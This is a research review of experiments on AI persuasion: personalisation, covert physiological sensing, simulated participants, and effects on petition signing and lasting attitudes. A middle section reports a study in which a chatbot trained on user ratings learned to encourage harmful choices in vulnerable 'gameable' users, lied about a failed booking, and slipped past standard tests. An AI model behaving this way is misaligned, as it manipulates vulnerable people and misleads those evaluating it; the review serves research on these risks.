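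People's beliefs about their conversation partner can also affect how easily they are influenced. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies conducted with S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both groups and was instructed in both to argue against the participant's initial view. People who believed their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

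Because only the label differed, the quality of the model's arguments can't explain this result. Tomaino suggests that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its positions as fixed or hard-coded. People who don't expect to change their partner's mind have less reason to defend their own view, which makes them more open to the opposite one.

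The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the label's effect, because the researchers randomised the label but not how much people argued. Someone who already finds the chatbot convincing will also argue less. A stronger test would randomly assign some participants to write an objection to each reply. If arguing back protects people, the label should make less difference for them.

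The label may also matter less on questions of fact. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that these conversations reduce belief whether or not people realise they are talking to an AI. This is consistent with Tomaino's result, since a conversation can persuade people under both labels and still persuade them more under one. Evidence may also persuade people of a factual claim regardless of who presents it, while on matters of taste, persuasion may depend more on whether people bother to object.

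### A small group that moves a long way

An average can look harmless while a few people move a long way. Suppose a chat moves 95% of people by 1 point and the other 5% by 40 points:

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 40 = 2.95$$

A trial would report an effect of about 3 points. With 500 people in the persuaded group, about 25 would belong to the susceptible minority, and researchers could not tell them apart from others whose second rating was much higher because of ordinary noise. Comparing the spread of ratings between the groups could reveal that such a minority exists, but with ordinary noise of 20 points this would take roughly 1,100 people per group.

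Standard subgroups are too broad to identify the most susceptible people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI outperformed human persuaders in nearly every subgroup they examined, and Google DeepMind found differences between India and the other two countries. But a highly susceptible 5% could be spread across every age group and country. Even the most movable quarter of participants in the conspiracy experiments is five times as large as such a minority.

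A screening questionnaire would have to be far more accurate than StP-II to pick out these people. Suppose it correctly flags 80% of the susceptible 5% and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 40 who are highly susceptible and 95 who are not, so about 70% of its flags would be false alarms. That might be acceptable if the only consequence is an extra warning, but not if flagged people lose access to a service. A more accurate test would also help fraudsters choose their targets.

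The most susceptible people may be missing from the data. Someone in a mental health crisis, or with early dementia, is less likely to sign up for a paid online study and more likely to fail its attention checks. Jones and colleagues dropped 65 of the 486 people who completed their third experiment, some for wrong answers to questions as easy as 2 + 2. Such exclusions filter out careless answers, but they would also remove people who have trouble concentrating.

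Ethics boards require additional protection for children and for adults who may be unable to give informed consent, so researchers can't simply recruit them and try to mislead them. Researchers usually end a trial by explaining what was false, but this may not work for someone who has trouble understanding or remembering the explanation. It would be indefensible to randomly assign people with delusions to a chatbot that encourages those delusions, however useful the estimate might be.

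Researchers can run safer studies by testing persuasion that benefits the participant, such as encouragement to keep a medical appointment, or by using trivial questions like the one about the bathtub. But people who readily accept helpful or trivial advice may resist a harmful request, and the reverse is also possible. Reports of real harm can show that a chatbot's user came to believe something dangerous, but not that the chatbot caused the belief.

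## What if the model adapts to the person?

A questionnaire like StP-II is meant to identify susceptible people before the conversation starts. But a chatbot can use what it learns about each person to choose its arguments. Part of its ability is then the ability to exploit that person's susceptibility, so its influence on them is no longer the sum of separate scores for the model and the person.

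In this invented example, model A argues with statistics and model B with stories about individuals. The figures are effects in points.

| | People moved by statistics | People moved by stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| Model B | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |

By their averages, the models are equally able and the groups equally susceptible. Adding up the scores predicts 10 points in every cell, and each prediction is off by 4 points. All the variation comes from the match between model and person, which is *c* in the earlier equation.

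Now suppose that model C can argue either way and tries to work out which kind of person it is talking to. If it always guesses correctly, it moves everyone 14 points. An analysis would credit it with 4 points more ability than A or B, although those points exist only because people differ and C can tell them apart. If it guesses correctly with probability *q*, its average effect is

$$14q + 6(1-q)$$

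That is 12.4 points at 80% accuracy and 10 points if C guesses at random. If 90% of the audience prefers statistics, model A would score 13.2 points without adapting, more than C would at 80% accuracy. Adapting helps only if people differ enough and the model can identify those differences accurately enough. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested campaign advertisements and found similar effects on all kinds of voters, which would leave little to gain from adapting.

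A model can adapt in three ways. Someone can give it data about the person before the conversation, it can adjust to the person's reactions during the conversation, or its developer can train it on many users' reactions beforehand.

### Giving the model a profile

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 Americans to debate either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes. Each participant defended an assigned side on one of 30 topics, such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The outcome was how far participants agreed with their opponent's side after the debate, on a five-point scale. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

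| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of the data. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the data, along with an instruction to "astutely use this information":

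$$\frac{1.812}{1.219} \approx 1.49$$

The data therefore raised the odds by about 49%. The published P-value of 0.04 implies an interval from roughly 2% to 117%. With 150 debates per condition, the trial could reliably detect only an increase of about 70% or more, and trials that small tend to overestimate the effects they find. An earlier preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives almost the same headline figure (81.7%), but it isn't a replication because it covers the first 820 participants of the same trial.

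In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report a much larger trial that found no gain from tailoring. They showed most of their 8,587 American participants a 200-word message by GPT-4 on one of four political issues. Compared with no message, a generic message raised support by 6.2 percentage points and one tailored to the reader's true attributes raised it by 4.8. The P-value for this difference implies an interval from about 3.6 points in favour of the generic message to 0.8 points in favour of the tailored one, so the trial rules out all but a small benefit from tailoring. Telling GPT-4 nine facts about the reader instead of one made no significant difference.

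Other research also points to small gains or none. Personal data added 0.4 points in the *Levers* trials. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment on the Polish presidential election in which removing personalisation did not make the chatbot less effective.

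Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report more positive results in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, they used OpenAI's models to write messages for particular personalities, values or motivations. One iPhone advertisement was written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". People generally preferred advertisements that matched their own extraversion or openness to experience, but matching on agreeableness made no difference.

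### Why the results differ

One possible reason is the kind of data. Teeny and Matz argued in a published letter that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected a null result because they used simple demographic facts instead of psychological traits. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts pointed out that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns actually have such data. The debate trial also counts against the letter's explanation, since it found a gain with the same kind of facts.

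The comparison message probably matters more. In six of their seven sub-studies, Matz and colleagues compared the tailored message with one written for a different kind of person. Hackenburg and Margetts compared theirs with a generic message meant to persuade anyone. In the invented table, a matching argument beats a mismatched one by 8 points, but its lead over a message that combines statistics and stories could be much smaller.

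The choice of outcome also matters, because finding an advertisement effective is not the same as being influenced by it. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how effective they found an advertisement. In one sub-study, 320 people each saw one iPhone advertisement and one political speech. They rated messages that matched their extraversion or political ideology as more effective, but matching did not significantly increase what they were willing to pay or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also used perceived persuasiveness to test political advertisements matched to personality.

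Small gains are also hard to detect. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment for people's first answers, a trial needs about 22,000 people per group to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points.

Noels and colleagues argue that a personalised system has every option a generic one has, so researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best and by how much, not whether it can work. This is true in principle, but a model may not choose the best option. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring cut GPT-4's effect from 11.9 to 7.3 points on the issue of sanctions against China. They suggest that the model may have misjudged what particular groups believe or reduced them to stereotypes.

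### False profiles and exchanged messages

To isolate adaptation, researchers have to vary what the model knows about the person and keep everything else the same. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a design that can't do this, because every group that read persuasive texts got personalised ones and only the control group read texts that were not personalised. Any difference from the control group therefore combines the effects of persuasion and personalisation.

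A better design randomly gives the model a true profile, a false one or none. Comparing true profiles with none shows whether tailoring helps overall. Comparing true profiles with false ones shows whether the message has to fit the person, since the model tailors its message in both cases. Hackenburg and Margetts included a false-profile group, whose messages raised support by 3.1 points. The overall result then splits into two parts:

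$$\underbrace{4.83 - 6.20}_{\text{true} - \text{none}} = \underbrace{(3.12 - 6.20)}_{\text{false} - \text{none}} + \underbrace{(4.83 - 3.12)}_{\text{true} - \text{false}} = -3.08 + 1.71$$

Tailoring a message to the wrong person lowered its effect by about 3 points, and tailoring it to the right person recovered fewer than 2 of those points. That recovery is not significantly different from zero (implied interval −0.6 to 4.1). It could also overstate the value of knowing the reader, because a message aimed at the wrong kind of person may put people off.

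Researchers can also show each text to both the person it was written for and someone else. This keeps differences in the quality of the texts from affecting the comparison between matched and mismatched readers. If model B in the invented table were 3 points better with everyone, the matched and mismatched averages would each rise by 1.5 points, and the gap between them would stay at 8.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) used this method with appeals for six cancer charities. Human writers and GPT-4.5 wrote short social media posts for 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw three kinds of post from both the human writers and GPT-4.5: a generic post, one for their own group and one for a contrasting group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man also saw posts written for young, non-religious, left-leaning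 women. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, donors gave 3.8 percentage points more of their donations to matched posts than to mismatched ones (interval 0.3 to 7.3), but matched posts had no significant advantage over generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, matched posts had an advantage of 8.3 points over mismatched posts and 7.2 over generic ones. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so better tailoring by the model can't explain the larger advantage. The human writers in the second experiment were new and wrote for people like themselves, which may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance.

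The charities competed for the same 10 cents, so the experiments show that a matched appeal can draw money away from other appeals, but not that tailoring makes people give more in total.

### Adjusting during the conversation

Every chatbot adapts to some extent, because its replies depend on what the person has just written. Researchers can't easily remove this adaptation by replaying one person's chat to another, since the replies would no longer fit. They could instead have the model interview people without trying to persuade them, then write a persuasive message for each person. They would then randomly give each person either their own message or one written for another interviewee on the same topic.

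Another option is to vary whether the model receives an extra source of information about the person. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this with heart rate and pupil size in *Sensed but Not Told*. Their 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured both, and each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of these, the underlying model, GPT-4 Turbo, received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

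While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Across the whole study, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with the signals, on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without. After the disclosure, the gap in the persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so the order of the conversations could also explain the smaller gap.

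The researchers switched the signals and the instructions on together, so the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's feelings correctly. With both on, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% otherwise. The instructions may simply have made it more assertive with everyone.

In a preliminary test, the team separated the effects of the signals and the instructions. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both, but in only 15.1% with instructions alone and 2.8% with signals alone. This shows that the signals affected what the model wrote, but it doesn't show whether they helped it persuade. The team did not test the model with the same instructions but another participant's heart rate and pupil size. If the model persuaded people just as well with that data, its success would not depend on reading the person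 correctly.

### Training on users' reactions

Developers can also train a model on users' ratings of its replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to examine what could go wrong. In most of their tests, the small open model Llama 3 8B played both the chatbot and the users who rated it. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards replies with high ratings and away from replies with low ratings.

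In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they felt tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some, called "gameable", rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still treating the others appropriately. It recognised gameable users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also emerged when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

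Ordinary tests can easily miss such behaviour. If 2% of users were gameable and the chatbot behaved harmfully with 90% of them, 1.8% of all conversations would be affected, and a random sample of 100 conversations would contain no harmful case 16% of the time. A test without any gameable users would never find a case. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

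Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour hardly reduced it, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in a setting where the chatbot had learned to lie that a failed booking had succeeded, it learned after this filtering to talk users out of booking instead.

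The study shows that training for approval can lead a model to target certain users without anyone intending it. It measures propensity, not capability, because no real person's beliefs or actions changed. It also can't show how many real users would reward harmful replies, or whether a model could recognise those users as easily as it did from the notes. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter even if such users are rare, since 2% of users was enough. Their argument holds only if those users' ratings are consistent enough for the training to pick up.

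The team considers an experiment with real users too costly and possibly unethical. It cites research by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead human raters. But a model usually has no information about the person rating it, so this research is stronger evidence that models can learn to deceive than that they can learn to target particular people. Researchers could test targeting harmlessly by asking volunteers from one small group, such as nurses, to reward replies that rhyme, and checking whether the model learns to rhyme only for nurses.

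## Can simulated users stand in for people?

Simulated users, such as those in the study by Williams and colleagues, avoid the cost of a trial with people. They also let researchers observe both potential outcomes, because a simulated participant can have the persuasive chat, lose all memory of it, and then have the unrelated chat. Researchers can test every persuader on the same participant, so susceptibility can't explain any difference between the persuaders. They can also test whether a chatbot will urge a simulated participant to join a terrorist group without endangering anyone. But the results apply to people only if people react to persuasion as the simulated participants do.

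### A participant with a hidden profile

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuArena, a test environment with 120 scenarios on subjects such as healthcare, financial advice and personal relationships. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer tries to persuade Marcus Webb, the head of critical care, to replace a sepsis treatment protocol that Webb helped develop. One language model plays the officer and another plays Webb.

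Only the model playing Webb is given his hidden profile. His resistance type is "entrenched belief", so he demands evidence and becomes more resistant at any hint of an administrative motive. Other participants feel that their identity is under threat, dislike pressure or have mixed feelings. Webb moderately trusts the officer's ability and integrity but doubts that she means well. He is also hiding two complications that his protocol caused.

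At every turn, Webb's model works through a fixed list of checks. It ends the conversation if the persuader has offered nothing new for two turns and rejects any request that conflicts with Webb's values. It accepts fully only when the persuader has resolved every important concern. The main score is the share of scenarios that end in full acceptance within ten turns.

After each turn, software copies the conversation and asks the simulated user in the copy yes-or-no questions, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The software records the probabilities of "yes" and "no", then deletes the copy. The questions never appear in the original conversation, so the measurement can't disturb it. Jordan and colleagues found that asking people for an early rating can shrink the effect.

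Liu and colleagues used these readings to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade. It won full acceptance in 52.5% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of five models without this training. Qwen3-14B played the participants. When other models played the same profiles in half of the scenarios, the trained persuader's score ranged from 45% to 75%, so the choice of participant model mattered about as much as the training. The trained persuader beat the other persuaders with all three sets of participants, but the researchers have not yet tested it on people.

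### One number for two abilities

A score of 52.5% belongs to a persuader and a listener together. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had language models try to convince one another of false facts, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. They defined the persuader's ability as its success rate, *P*, and the listener's resistance as

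$$R = 1 - P$$

If the persuader succeeds 60% of the time, its ability is 60% and the listener's resistance is 40%. An ordinary persuader with a gullible listener and an excellent persuader with a stubborn one could both produce these figures. In this invented example, the cells show success rates:

| | Listener X | Listener Y | Persuader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader A | 60% | 30% | 45% |
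| Persuader B | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Listener's average resistance | 25% | 55% | |

A laboratory that tests only A on X will report an ability of 60% and a resistance of 40%, and so will one that tests only B on Y. Testing both A and B on both X and Y shows that B is 30 points more persuasive than A and that Y is 30 points more resistant than X. Item response models also need data with overlapping pairs like these.

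Ju and colleagues tested four models in every combination of persuader and listener. Falcon 3 7B was the most successful with listeners that were easy to persuade, while Qwen 2.5 7B did better with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which were harder to persuade. So which of the two is the better persuader depends on the listener. In later tests of eleven rhetorical strategies, each model tried to persuade itself. Those tests can compare strategies, because the persuader and listener stay the same, but they can't compare the models as persuaders.

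Simulated listeners vary widely in how easily they are misled. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-4o write messages arguing for wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. On average across three subject areas, the basic messages misled Llama 3.2-3B on 96.5% of questions and GPT-4o-mini on 28.3%. By the formula, GPT-4o's ability would be 96.5% with the first listener and 28.3% with the second. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant, since the messages misled the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 more often than the 7-billion-parameter one.

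### Average effects

Simulation has worked best for forecasting the average effects of survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 experiments. The simulated and actual effects correlated at 0.85, and GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, but low for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups.

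Simulated effects can correlate highly with the effects on real people and still be the wrong size. If three messages move people 2, 4 and 6 points but move simulated people 6, 12 and 18, the correlation is perfect, but every simulated effect is three times as large as the real one.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, compared GPT-4's forecasts with a forecast that no treatment has any effect. They counted a forecast as a match if an equivalence test placed it within 0.2 standard deviations of the human result. GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects, but the no-effect forecast also matched 42 of those 58. The other 16 are better evidence of GPT-4's predictive ability, because random noise around zero would have produced only about 1.6 such matches.

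GPT-4's squared error was only 10% smaller than the no-effect forecast's. When the researchers multiplied its forecasts by a correction factor learned from the other experiments, the error became 66% smaller. GPT-4 was therefore much better at telling large effects from small ones than at estimating their size, and human data could correct much of the error.

Shao and colleagues also re-created two experiments in which people learned how others in their country view climate change, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 playing the participants. Beliefs about what others think shifted by 0.351 standard deviations among real people and 0.065 among simulated participants. The simulation matched the human results on three of four tests of what people intended to do, but a forecast of no effect matched all four.

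### Individual people

Forecasts for individuals are much worse. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six language models then each simulated every participant, using the person's demographics, personality scores and actual first answer.

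On a five-point scale, the simulated final answers differed from the real ones by an average of 0.64 points (Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.90 points (Llama 3.3 70B). For five of the six models, errors in the two directions roughly cancelled out, so comparing only the averages would have hidden them. The simulated participants changed their minds more often than people did, but usually by less. Removing demographics and personality from the instructions made no consistent difference. Without the person's real first answer, all six models failed to match people even on average.

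The models also couldn't predict which comments a person would find convincing. The correlations between simulated and real rankings ranged from −0.04 to 0.02. People disagreed about the comments far more than the simulated participants did, and a test of who is susceptible to what depends on those disagreements.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark replies that change their mind. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts, and asked eight models to play the original poster. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these errors may come from the data, since a poster may never have read an unsuccessful reply.

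The models' errors also differed in direction. Half of the replies had changed the poster's mind. GLM-4.7 missed successful replies in 30.9% of all its judgments and wrongly accepted unsuccessful ones in 13.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's figures were 8.0% and 37.6%. The shares of replies that they accepted were therefore

$$50 - 30.9 + 13.4 = 32.5\% \qquad 50 - 8.0 + 37.6 = 79.6\%$$

The same arguments would look weak to a researcher who used GLM and very strong to one who used Gemini. Averaging several models may not help much, because the models agreed with one another much more than with people. For example, people responded better to replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

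Models that read whole conversations forecast individual changes better in the PUPPET study, though the person's first rating may explain much of their success.

### Do rankings of persuaders agree?

Two studies show that the ranking of models by persuasiveness can change with the listener. Simulated users may therefore mislead even a developer who only wants to know whether a new model is more persuasive than the old one. A simulation that halved every effect would still answer that question correctly, because the ranking would stay the same.

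In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with human persuaders. The persuader had to get someone to choose a particular policy proposal by revealing some facts about the options and holding back others. These are the success rates when the persuader didn't know in advance what the listener knew or wanted:

| Listener | Human persuaders | o3 |
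|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | 29% | 6% |
| People playing an assigned role | 34% | 51% |
| People with their own preferences | 37% | 43% |

o3 lost badly with the bot but not with people. Its leads in the lower two rows are not statistically significant, so the evidence supports a lost disadvantage more firmly than a reversed ranking. The bot answered questions but never volunteered information, and always chose the best option on the facts it had. The researchers also applied the bot's decision rule to o3's conversations with the role-players. The rule would have picked o3's proposal in 2% of them, whereas the people picked it in 51%. The bot was a test of planning and did not have to resemble a person, but anyone who used it to estimate o3's influence would have been badly wrong.

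Simulated listeners that run on language models can fail in the opposite way, by giving in too easily. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) uses a "naive" persuader that just repeats that a claim is true or false. On a 100-point scale, an ordinary language model playing the participant moved 7.6 points more in response to these assertions than to GPT-5's arguments. In one example about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments left the simulated participant's support at 3%, while repeated assertion raised it to 92%.

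The researchers also built a simulated participant whose beliefs follow explicit rules of probability, using a language model only to interpret messages and write replies. The naive persuader moved this participant's beliefs 6.9 points less than GPT-5 did. Among six persuaders, the naive one ranked second with the ordinary simulated participant and last with the rule-based one. The real participants talked only to GPT-5, so the study can't establish which full ranking is correct, though it is hard to believe one that puts mere repetition above most leading models.

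A test of forecasting accuracy would not have revealed this problem. With data from 76 people on one topic, the average error was 14.3 points for the rule-based participant and 14.5 for the ordinary one. Using the answers of another person with similar starting beliefs as the forecast gave an error of 15.1 points. This benchmark is easy to beat because a single person's answers are noisy.

### Where simulation is useful

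Simulated participants are best suited to measuring how often a model tries to persuade, as in the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that even there, simulated participants may not resist as real users would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on tasks unrelated to persuasion, and found the simulated users more cooperative and less likely to push back. Simulation would therefore understate how often a model makes threats if it does so only when someone objects.

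Simulated participants are also reasonable for early screening if the candidates differ a lot. The correlation of 0.85 comes from experiments on many different subjects, while the near-zero correlations come from ranking three comments on one topic. A simulation may help choose between broad approaches but not between two similar messages. Training a persuader on simulated participants is riskier, because training will reward anything that sways them, including bare repetition if that works.

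Simulation is a poor way to find a small group of highly susceptible people. Such people may not appear unless a researcher writes them into the profiles, and then the researcher is assuming how many there are and how they react. Running more simulated conversations makes the estimate more precise but does not correct those assumptions.

### What would justify wider use?

The most useful validation would give people and simulated participants the same persuaders, topics and starting ratings. It should include the naive persuader, which real people presumably resist, and enough serious ones that the simulation is unlikely to match people's ranking by chance. A simulation that ranks three persuaders at random has a one in six chance of matching the human order. With six persuaders, the chance is one in 720.

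The human sample also has to be large. Shao and colleagues calculate that showing a match within 0.2 standard deviations takes more than about 136 people in each of two groups, and a match within 0.1 takes more than about 540, however many conversations researchers simulate. These minimums assume almost perfect agreement. The experiments should also be new, because a model may recognise published ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of the two climate studies in all 20 checks, although it did not reproduce the published figure.

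Claims about individuals need a harder test, which is whether the simulation predicts each person's change in rating better than their first rating alone does. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) offers a model for the design, with 19 preregistered studies that compare each simulated answer with the real person's answer.

Researchers would have to repeat the validation whenever they change the model that plays the participant. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user changed the measured success rate of the same AI assistant by nearly 9 percentage points. Direct validation is impossible for the most dangerous topics, and a simulation validated on charity appeals and tax policy might still be wrong about recruitment to a terrorist group.

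## Do experimental effects carry over to action, later months and ordinary use?

Even a perfect simulation of a persuasion trial would predict only what paid participants tell researchers a few minutes after a chat. Anyone worried about elections or fraud also needs to know what people do, what they still believe months later, and how often they have such chats without being paid.

### Signing petitions and giving money

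Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured attitudes and actions in two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain, some of whom took part in both. Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. An AI model then tried to get about four-fifths of participants to sign their petition, without revealing this aim. The rest had an unrelated chat. The chats lasted seven minutes on average.

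To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and press a button. Only those who completed every step counted as signers.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, the persuasive chats raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. The chats also led participants to give the organisation 8 pence more of a bonus that ranged from 50 pence to £4. Participants could then click up to 100 times to raise more money for it. Persuaded participants clicked 2.3 more times, but this difference was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty. In the second experiment, with 9,950 people, the chats raised signing by 19.7 points. The models, the persuasion strategies and some of the petitions differed from those in the first experiment, so the larger figure doesn't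 show that AI had become more persuasive.

Participants signed during the study, so some may have done it to please the researchers, although it meant handing over a real email address.

### Do the best persuaders on attitudes also get the most signatures?

The first experiment tested five models with three kinds of instruction each, making 15 persuasive conditions. Across these conditions, the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it correlated at only 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to how AI affects behaviour.

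The correlations alone are weak evidence for this because there were few conditions. Their approximate 95% intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second, so both results are compatible with a fairly strong link.

Noise also pulls a correlation towards zero. In the second experiment, a test of whether the eight strategies differed in their effect on signing gave a value of 22.42, where noise alone would give about 7. Roughly 7/22.42, or 31%, of the variation between the signing estimates was therefore noise, which leaves a reliability of 0.69. Suppose that the attitude estimates had a reliability of 0.8 and that the true correlation was also 0.8. The expected correlation would then be about

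$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.69 \times 0.8} \approx 0.6$$

With only eight strategies, a result of 0.18 or lower would still occur about one time in eight if the true link were strong. Noise could therefore have completely hidden a strong link, though this is unlikely.

Two other results make a strong link between changing attitudes and getting signatures less plausible. In the first experiment, telling the model to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but was no better at producing signatures. In the second, this instruction was among the best for attitudes and the worst for signing (16.2 points, compared with about 20 for the others). The amount participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes in both experiments (0.87 and 0.85), but not with the effect on signing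 (−0.15 and −0.16).

All eight strategies increased signing, so a trial that measures attitudes can still show that a model influences people, but it may be misleading about which model or strategy will get them to act. This matters for the *Levers* trials and the opinion experiments in the expert comparison, which favoured the information strategy because it worked well on attitudes.

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues had a similar mismatch: promoting conspiracy theories raised belief but hardly changed people's mock posts. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their household budget. The AI generally advised them to cut back. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but did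 not improve their understanding of economic concepts.

### Supporters act, opponents change their minds

In the petition experiments, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did. A questionnaire used to identify susceptible people would therefore have to pick out different people depending on whether the outcome is an attitude rating or a signature.

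Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising sympathisers are separate processes. A single process could also produce this pattern if people sign only once their support is strong enough. Suppose people sign when their support reaches 6 on a seven-point scale. A chat that moves an opponent from 2 to 4 changes their attitude a lot but doesn't lead them to sign, while a chat that moves a sympathiser from 5.8 to 6 barely changes their attitude but does lead them to sign. The researchers checked that the pattern wasn't merely due to supporters having little room to move on the scale, but this doesn't rule out a threshold for signing.

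### What was left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants in their expert comparison to a follow-up survey. In total, 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table gives the effects for these people in percentage points, relative to an unrelated chat.

| | Just after the chat | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
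|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The AI's effect had shrunk by about 85% but was still detectable. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk by about 95%, but the interval is wide enough that a quarter of the original effect could have remained. The survey therefore doesn't show that persuasion by AI lasts longer than persuasion by people. About 69% of the original participants returned, at similar rates in the AI and human groups. The team had not registered this analysis in advance.

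About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on how much people donated.

A wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points may have been real persuasion that faded, or partly politeness that ended with the session, and a follow-up survey can't show which.

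Persuasive effects can start to fade within weeks. Velez and colleagues ran a pilot in which a chatbot either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The difference between the groups was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later, and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant. But in the 2024 study on debunking conspiracy theories, the effect persisted for two months, so how long an effect lasts may depend on the topic or type of belief.

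Repeated conversations could offset the decline. If each one adds 5 points, and half of the accumulated effect survives until the next, the total approaches

$$\frac{5}{1 - 0.5} = 10 \text{ points}$$

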